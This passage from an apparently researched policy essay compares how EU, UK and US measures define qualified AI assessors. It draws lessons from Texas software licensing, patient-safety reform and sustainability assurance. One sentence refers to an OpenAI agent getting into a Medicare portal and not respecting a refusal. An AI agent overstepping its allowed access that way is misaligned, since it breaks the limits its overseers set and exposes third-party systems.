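One reason for the delay was that the *harmonised standards* were not ready. These are European technical standards that turn a general duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into specific requirements that a company can meet and an assessor can check. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Whoever writes the standards therefore has a good deal of influence over what later assessors look for.

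The AI Act mainly recognises the expertise of JTC 21, a joint committee of the two European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send experts to it. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Trade unions and consumer groups have a right to take part, but someone has to pay for participants' time, which large companies can easily afford.

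The count shows who employs the experts but not their professions. A committee member from Microsoft could be a safety engineer, a lawyer or a machine-learning researcher. Even so, an ethicist without an employer willing to fund years of meetings is likely to have less influence on how fairness is defined than a company that sells hiring software.

The EU comes closer to recognising model evaluators in its separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission selects a *scientific panel* of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office, the department that supervises these models. The panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may also appoint panel members or other outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It chooses people for their scientific or technical expertise and their independence from developers, and its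 2025 call for members mentioned subjects such as model evaluation and cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, including with fines.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. For the most capable models, it requires "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. These evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. An accountant's auditing skills alone would not meet these requirements, which are probably the clearest description of a model evaluator in any official document.

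The Code is less strict about whether an external evaluation takes place. A developer need not use external evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but the developer is also the first to judge whether an applicant is qualified. The AI Office can question that judgement later.

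### Britain tries to build a profession first

The British government addressed the qualifications of AI assessors before requiring anyone to hire one. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in which *assurance* covers audits, tests, impact assessments and certification. The department had earlier estimated that 524 firms in Britain offered AI assurance in some form, and it worried that buyers could not tell good firms from bad ones.

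The roadmap considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the assurance processes they use, and accrediting the companies that provide assurance. The department preferred to begin with the professionals, because AI standards were too immature to support much certification of processes, whereas people in the trade could already start agreeing on how a competent assessor behaves. It planned to form a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework. These could become the basis of a professional certificate.

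This is the most direct attempt by any of these governments to create an occupation of AI assessors. It starts with a code and a certificate, the features of a profession that Abbott thought mattered least, although the skills framework could force people to agree on what the profession's abstract knowledge is. Accountants, algorithm auditors and evaluators would probably each want the framework to resemble their own training.

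The department also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance, with the first round due in spring 2026. The fund and the planned code give no assessor an exclusive right to the work, and companies can ignore both. The government has relied on its own evaluators at the AI Security Institute to assess the most dangerous capabilities, as it did before the NCSC's warning of 1 December 2026.

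New York has started something similar on a smaller scale. In November 2026 it launched a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). A public laboratory avoids some of the problem of who pays the assessor, but it will still need either the developers' permission or a law to see their unreleased models.

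### Accreditation and the case against state licences

A licence is legal permission to do a job. *Accreditation* means that a recognised body has checked an organisation's competence. Organisations without accreditation may or may not be allowed to do the same work. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee them.

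The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from voluntary company fees. A developer could not choose a friendly auditor or punish a strict one by switching to another. Garcia and Singh compare this to financial auditing, where an independent board under government supervision oversees the firms that audit public companies. But public companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the clearinghouse would be stricter in this respect.

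They prefer this arrangement to direct regulation partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The worry is reasonable, but the clearinghouse would answer to the same government. The opt-in fee is another weakness. Unless Congress made membership a condition of something companies wanted, those that expected a bad result could stay out, much as New York employers could decide that the hiring law did not apply to them.

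State licensing faces more objections. OpenAI's complaint about fragmented oversight has some merit, because an evaluator could need different approvals in California, Massachusetts and Illinois to test the same model. There are few experienced evaluators, and the extra paperwork would leave them less time for testing. A federal licence would solve that problem, but Congress has not created one, and states have little reason to wait indefinitely.

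The lack of agreed methods is a problem at any level of government. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. A licensing exam written now might test people on methods that stop working with the next model, and it could favour the organisations that helped write it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposal by OpenAI, saying that it specifies the pre-emption of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods and assessor institutions that everything else depends on.

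These are good reasons to license cautiously, and they make the FRONTIER Act's approach of reviewing each organisation's plan seem more suitable than an exam. They are weaker reasons for having no qualification at all, because if nobody can yet say what a good evaluation is, a developer that picks its own evaluator can't either.

### Which measures name a profession?

The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026. The California laws are left out because they have been covered already.

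| Measure | Who may assess | What qualifies them | Who decides | What they assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor | Competence, including experience of hiring frontier-safety experts | Developer | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: audit | Outside auditor | Same competence test | Developer | Compliance with the developer's framework; internal controls | Bill in the House |
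| FRONTIER Act: assessment | Licensed IVO | Adequate methods, staff qualifications, independence from the industry | Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Same bill |
| Massachusetts: audit | Outside auditor | Illinois competence test | Developer | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Passed by the Senate; in conference |
| Massachusetts: evaluation | Outside evaluator | Independence; other standards not yet written | Developer, later under the attorney general's standards | Catastrophic risks of the models | Same bill |
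| Anthropic's June framework | Qualified evaluator | Published standards, perhaps a licence | Government agency | Four catastrophic risks | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluator | No licence | Commerce Department keeps the register | Developers and their frontier models | Draft under revision |
| EU AI Act | Notified body, for some systems | Independence; technical, legal and scientific staff | National authorities | Conformity with the Act | Duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
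| EU scientific panel | Experts appointed by the Commission | Scientific or technical expertise, independence | European Commission | Risks of general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluator | Expertise in the risk, skill in evaluating models, security | Developer at first | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
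| UK roadmap | Certified professional | Code of ethics and skills framework | Professional scheme, still to be built | AI systems in general | Voluntary plan |
| Federation of American Scientists | Accredited auditor | Minimum standards | Federal clearinghouse | Safety evaluations and audits | Proposal |

None of them requires a member of an existing profession to do the work. Illinois and Massachusetts come closest, with a phrase that accountants already use, but neither requires an accountant. The Code of Practice also comes close, because few people other than model evaluators would meet its requirements.

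The assessor's task often favours one group even when the clause on qualifications doesn't. An audit of internal controls suits accountants, a test of whether AI helps with biological weapons suits evaluators, and a conformity assessment suits product testers. Ethicists get very little from the American measures because nearly all of them concern catastrophes, and most of the harms ethicists study aren't catastrophes. Safety engineers do better in Europe, where AI in a medical device goes through a system built for physical products.

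Developers would still make many of the practical decisions. If a law requires only "demonstrated competence" and no official checks it beforehand, the first auditor treated as qualified is whichever one a developer hires. Illinois could dispute the choice after reading the report, but by then the audit would be done and other companies would have an example of an acceptable auditor.

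## What do earlier contests over safety and audit work suggest?

The contests over software, hospital safety and companies' sustainability reports have gone on long enough to see who got the work and, less clearly, whether anyone did it better as a result. None of them was about AI, so any lesson for AI safety is an inference. At least once, a government tried to license technical experts before they had agreed on what a licence should require. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering, and Texas became the first American state to license people in it.

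### Texas licenses software engineers

In the United States, a licensed *professional engineer* may offer engineering services to the public and sign designs that a state has to approve, such as those for a road. The Texas board wanted a similar license for software engineers. It asked for help with the exam from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, and the IEEE Computer Society, part of a larger body of electrical engineers. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession.

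The ACM's council rejected licensing in May 1999, voting that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM left the two societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to the licence. It argued in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, that people would take a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce dependable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to promise that.

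Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, co-chaired an ACM task force on licensing people who write safety-critical software. The task force unanimously opposed licensing, and *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, gives its reasons. Every candidate would have to pass an eight-hour general exam covering chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, so the software questions would usually be out of date. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which test judgement poorly.

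The task force's most damaging objection to the licensing plan was that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company. Companies write almost all safety-critical software, so the licence would have covered consultants and teachers but hardly any of the people whose mistakes could kill someone.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Texas board and two IEEE bodies went ahead anyway and developed a national software engineering exam, which opened in 2013. Its first five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total, according to NCEES, the council that runs the engineering exams. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, while 317 took the one in chemical engineering. NCEES ended the software exam after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) quotes the council's exam director, Tim Miller, who thought it was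 hard to get people to sit an exam if state boards weren't regulating the work. IEEE-USA InSight noted that the general exam also put people off, because many competent software engineers had never studied its subjects.

After four years of licensing software engineers in Texas, two Rice University professors saw "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that no student had asked them about it. They had been sceptical from the start and did not measure software quality, but so few people were licensed that there was probably very little effect to measure.

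David Parnas, a veteran software engineer, thinks the licence failed because the law never gave it any force. In *Software Engineering* (Parnas, 2021), he argues that licensing developers achieves almost nothing without *demand-side legislation*, which reserves certain work for licensed people. Canada, a partial test of his argument, shows that such legislation also needs a clear boundary around the reserved work. Its provinces and territories give professional engineers the exclusive right to practise engineering, as an opponent of licensing explained in *Communications of the ACM*, and the profession has registered software engineers since 1999. Yet Engineers Canada admits that enforcing this right has been difficult, because software engineering is hard to separate from ordinary software development.

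The exemption for company employees is probably the most useful part of this story for AI, because most people who train frontier models are employees, like the programmers the Texas licence missed. Auditors and outside evaluators sell a service to other organisations, as many civil engineers do, so a licence or register is easier to apply to them. California's register of AI auditors may therefore have more effect than the Texas licence did.

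AI is easier to police than software in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models. A regulator could realistically check who works at each of them, whereas Texas had a whole software industry to deal with. But AI is also harder to police because it changes so quickly. An exam that was three years behind was already a problem for software in 2001, and would be useless for frontier models.

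### Who took charge of patient safety?

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It called for expertise from outside medicine, and plenty was available. Since the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, psychologists, engineers and other safety scientists had studied how accidents arise from interactions between people and complex systems. Some had already spoken at medical conferences.

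In *Still Not Safe* (2019), Robert Wears, a doctor, and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who studies organisations, argue that medicine pushed safety scientists aside. In their account, control went to clinicians who had become managers, at the expense of both outsiders and ordinary doctors. After 1999, governments wanting quick results launched safety programmes that began to crowd out the safety scientists. They call patient safety a reform movement "captured by the industry it set out to reform". In an interview, *'Still Not Safe' Book Details Patient Safety's Failure to Take Off*, Sutcliffe recalled that the idea for the book came partly from their earlier research, which had found that the field was losing psychologists, social scientists and engineers.

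They think the word "error" helped the managers. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, "error" draws attention to the nurse, and a manager can respond with training and reminders. A safety engineer would be more likely to look for a hazard, such as two drugs with similar names on the same shelf. *The Health Care Industry Needs to Be More Honest About Medical Errors* (Sutcliffe, 2019) gives the example of epinephrine and ephedrine. In Abbott's terms, whoever chose the diagnosis had largely chosen who would provide the treatment.

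Anaesthesia is the best evidence for their argument. Engineers worked inside anaesthesia departments for years before the 1999 report, and the specialty became much safer within a few decades. Better equipment explains part of the improvement, but Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues believe that what anaesthetists learned from safety science contributed far more than technology did (*The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology*, 2022).

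Neuhaus and colleagues also concluded that anaesthesia's collaboration with safety researchers from outside health care later declined. They analysed 1,036 publications on the specialty from 2000 to 2019 that cited *To Err Is Human*. Management topics such as quality improvement became more central, while human factors and safety culture faded from the main groups of keywords. The keywords are weak evidence of a decline in collaboration, because the study did not sort authors by discipline. The citation figures are mixed. The psychologist James Reason's share of all references fell from about 1.1% in 2000–2004 to 0.4% in 2015–2019, but the share for Rhona Flin, also a psychologist, rose from 0.4% to 0.8%.

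*The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of the same change in Britain's National Health Service, describes responsibility for preventing harm as spreading from clinicians to managers, regulators, scientists and others. Hospitals also borrowed ideas from aviation, such as training in simulators. This need not contradict Wears and Sutcliffe, because a hospital can adopt a technique without giving any authority to the people who developed it. AI laboratories did much the same when they adopted the safety case.

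It is also unclear whether excluding the outsiders harmed patients. Sutcliffe wrote in 2019 that medical errors were about as common as in 1999, which is probably too pessimistic. Between 2010 and 2019, recorded harm to heart-attack patients in American hospitals fell from 218 to 139 events per 1,000 discharges, with similar falls for heart failure, pneumonia and major surgery. Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025) report in *Are We Safer Today?* that bloodstream infections from tubes in large veins, once thought unpreventable, fell by more than 80%. They credit a reliable way of counting the infections, research into the causes, and money to help hospitals act on that research. Checklists were part of the solution, although Sutcliffe had included them among the managers' weak remedies.

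Harm in hospitals is still common. Grimm (2022), in *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, reported that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2018 came to some harm, and that reviewers thought 43% of these events were preventable. Comparisons over time are difficult because studies detect harm in different ways. The Harvard study behind the 1999 report found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions, while a recent study found them in 23.6%. The newer study searched electronic records for warning signs and so caught much more, which means the figures can't be read as a sixfold rise in harm. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, since a company that watches its agents closely will seem to have worse agents than one that doesn't.

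Insiders at AI laboratories, like those in hospitals, control the workplace and decide which outsiders to let in. But machine-learning researchers, unlike doctors, have no long-established legal authority to defend, so they may have less reason to keep safety engineers out. Hospitals are also numerous and harm patients every day, so researchers can compare one hospital or method with another. There are too few frontier AI developers for such comparisons, and an AI catastrophe would be too rare and too destructive to learn from in this way. Experts still disagree about how much safer hospitals have become after 20 years of data, and AI developers will have replaced their models many times before anyone has comparable evidence about those models.

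### Accountants and the sustainability report

Many large companies pay an outsider to check their sustainability reports, which can cover water use and working conditions as well as emissions. Accountants compete for this work with engineering firms, environmental consultants and certification bodies. CalCPA was referring to part of this market when it offered climate disclosure as a model for AI.

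Audit firms do only a little more than half of sustainability assurance work. Their share was 57% in 2021 (IFAC, *Sustainability Assurance Engagements*, 2023), fell from 58% in 2022 to 55% in 2023 (AICPA and CIMA, 2025), then rose to 59% in 2024 (IFAC, 2026). All these figures come from accountants' own organisations. The latest figures cover only the 100 largest companies in each of six jurisdictions and the 50 largest in each of 16 others (Journal of Accountancy, *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves but obstacles remain*), so smaller companies may well choose differently.

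The market grew at the same time. About half of large companies had some of their figures checked in 2019, and three-quarters did in 2024. Accountants and their competitors could therefore both gain clients, which may have made the contest less bitter than one over a fixed amount of work.

The split of sustainability assurance work between audit firms and other providers varies widely by country. In 2021 other providers had most of the work in seven jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain and Japan. According to Accounting Today's *More companies get assurance on sustainability reporting*, American audit firms had only 28% of their market in 2023, up from 23% the year before. The same few large accountancy firms operate in nearly all of these places, so differences in skill can't explain much of the variation. National rules and habits probably explain more.

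Susan Coffey, who leads public accounting at the AICPA and its partner body CIMA, called auditors ideal for this work because of their education, strict independence rules and broad view of a company's business. She did not claim that they are better at measuring methane, and they don't need to be, because an accountancy firm can hire an engineer who is. The market shares show only which kind of firm did the work, so the accountants' 59% may include a good deal of engineering.

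It is harder to tell whether accountants do the work better than their competitors. Even if checked reports were more accurate than unchecked ones, the checking might not be the reason, because companies that take reporting seriously may be more likely to pay for checks. Most of the checks in the accountants' surveys were also limited in scope.

Lawmakers have not agreed on which profession should check companies' climate and sustainability reports. Australia requires a company's financial auditor to check its climate report. The EU's 2022 directive on sustainability reporting gave the job to auditors but let each member state admit other accredited providers. California's SB 253 requires providers to have experience with greenhouse-gas emissions but does not require them to be accountants.

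Accountants may have gained more from writing the rules for everybody. In 2024 the international board that sets auditing standards published ISSA 5000, a standard that both accountants and non-accountants can use to check sustainability reports. This is close to what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction, which psychiatrists once had over psychotherapy. Something similar could happen in AI if evaluators test systems under assurance standards that accountants wrote.

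The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement, because a test for dangerous capabilities can become obsolete with the next model. Evaluators of frontier models also have only a handful of possible clients, whereas a consultant who offends one company with a harsh report can look for work at thousands of others.

### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, proposes a much more forceful version for AI of what Texas attempted for software. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would complete some standardised training, prove their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, which they would help write for each field. Anyone who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose the right to work.

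Sharma argues that much of the harm AI does comes from bad engineering decisions. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing or predicting the disease from scans and found none fit for clinical use. She says engineers make such mistakes either because they don't know how to build better systems or because their employers tell them not to. She doubts that outsiders can correct this on their own, since governments lack the expertise and may side with the industry, and people who sue technology companies seldom win. She concludes that engineers need a duty to the public and enough power to act on it.

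This describes the pandemic tools well, because their developers made what reviewers called basic errors. It is less convincing for frontier models. When OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, an engineer could have connected fewer outside computers to the training run, but there was no accepted method for making a model respect a refusal.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi has suggested holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice cases. But he doubts that this suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature. A supporter of licensing software engineers made the same argument in Communications of the ACM, citing its record in other disciplines.

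The Texas experience gives that reply little support, since the prospect of a licence split the two computing societies instead of bringing them to agreement. But most engineers could ignore the Texas licence. Sharma's would be compulsory, which would give them a much stronger reason to agree on standards. The danger is that they would agree on whatever is easiest to examine.

Sharma's plan would also change who gets sued. American courts had rejected malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because they were not a licensed profession. The ACM task force feared that licences would end this protection and let juries and insurers decide what good engineering is. Sharma sees an advantage for engineers, who could defend themselves by showing that they had followed their profession's customary practice. This defence would protect a careful engineer from an unreasonable employer or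 jury, but it could also protect a profession whose customs are bad. Edelman found that courts had similarly accepted employers' own procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

Economists' usual objection to licensing is that it keeps people out. *Licensing Should Not Be Bigger in Texas* (Bordelon, Ginn and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a free-market think tank, argues that licences reduce competition and raise licence holders' wages, often without improving the service. Sharma accepts that a profession may use its powers to protect itself and treats this as a risk to counter. She also thinks some products should never reach the market, so for her some loss of competition is intended. That is a fair answer for medical tools. But frontier AI already has few competitors, and the largest companies could easily pay for training and exams that a new company might struggle to afford. A licence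 might also shut out the alignment researchers who entered the field through fellowships and forums.

Sharma would leave much of the discipline of engineers to their peers, but professions have a poor record of disciplining their own members. Eliot Freidson found in *Doctoring Together* (1975) that doctors in a group practice rarely did more about a colleague's bad work than talk to him or stop sending him patients. Sharma's plan would also let victims sue for malpractice, although the customs of the same peers would help decide who had been negligent. Such cases would also be hard to judge in AI because few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of those who do are colleagues, former colleagues or competitors of the accused.

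Employers are the hardest problem for any such plan, because an engineer who refuses to cut corners can lose the job to somebody who will. Sharma argues that employers would find a refusal much harder to get round if every possible replacement had a licence to lose. Parnas agrees that licensing would change the relationship between engineers and employers, and expects some employers to resist it for that reason. Licensing could work only if the law covered company employees.

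The small number of developers could help or hurt Sharma's plan. If a few hundred licensed engineers at one laboratory refused to release a model, the company could not easily replace them. But an engineer dismissed by one laboratory has few others to apply to, and the companies could move some of the work abroad. They could also give more of it to AI systems, which hold no licence that could be revoked. The plan depends on people making the important engineering decisions, and that becomes less certain as models do more of the research.

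Another proposal would create a statutory "AI architect". The name recalls construction, where the law often requires only the person who authorises a design to hold a licence, however many others worked on it. A similar rule for AI would avoid the need to decide which of a model's many contributors to license, a question the ACM task force could not answer for software. Its effect would depend largely on whether the law reserved the work for licence holders or protected only the title. In Britain only registered architects may call themselves architects, but anybody may design a building. If the law protected only the title, an AI laboratory could release models without an architect's approval. Requiring an architect's signature before a release would constrain the laboratory more, unless it was free to keep looking until it found an architect willing to sign.
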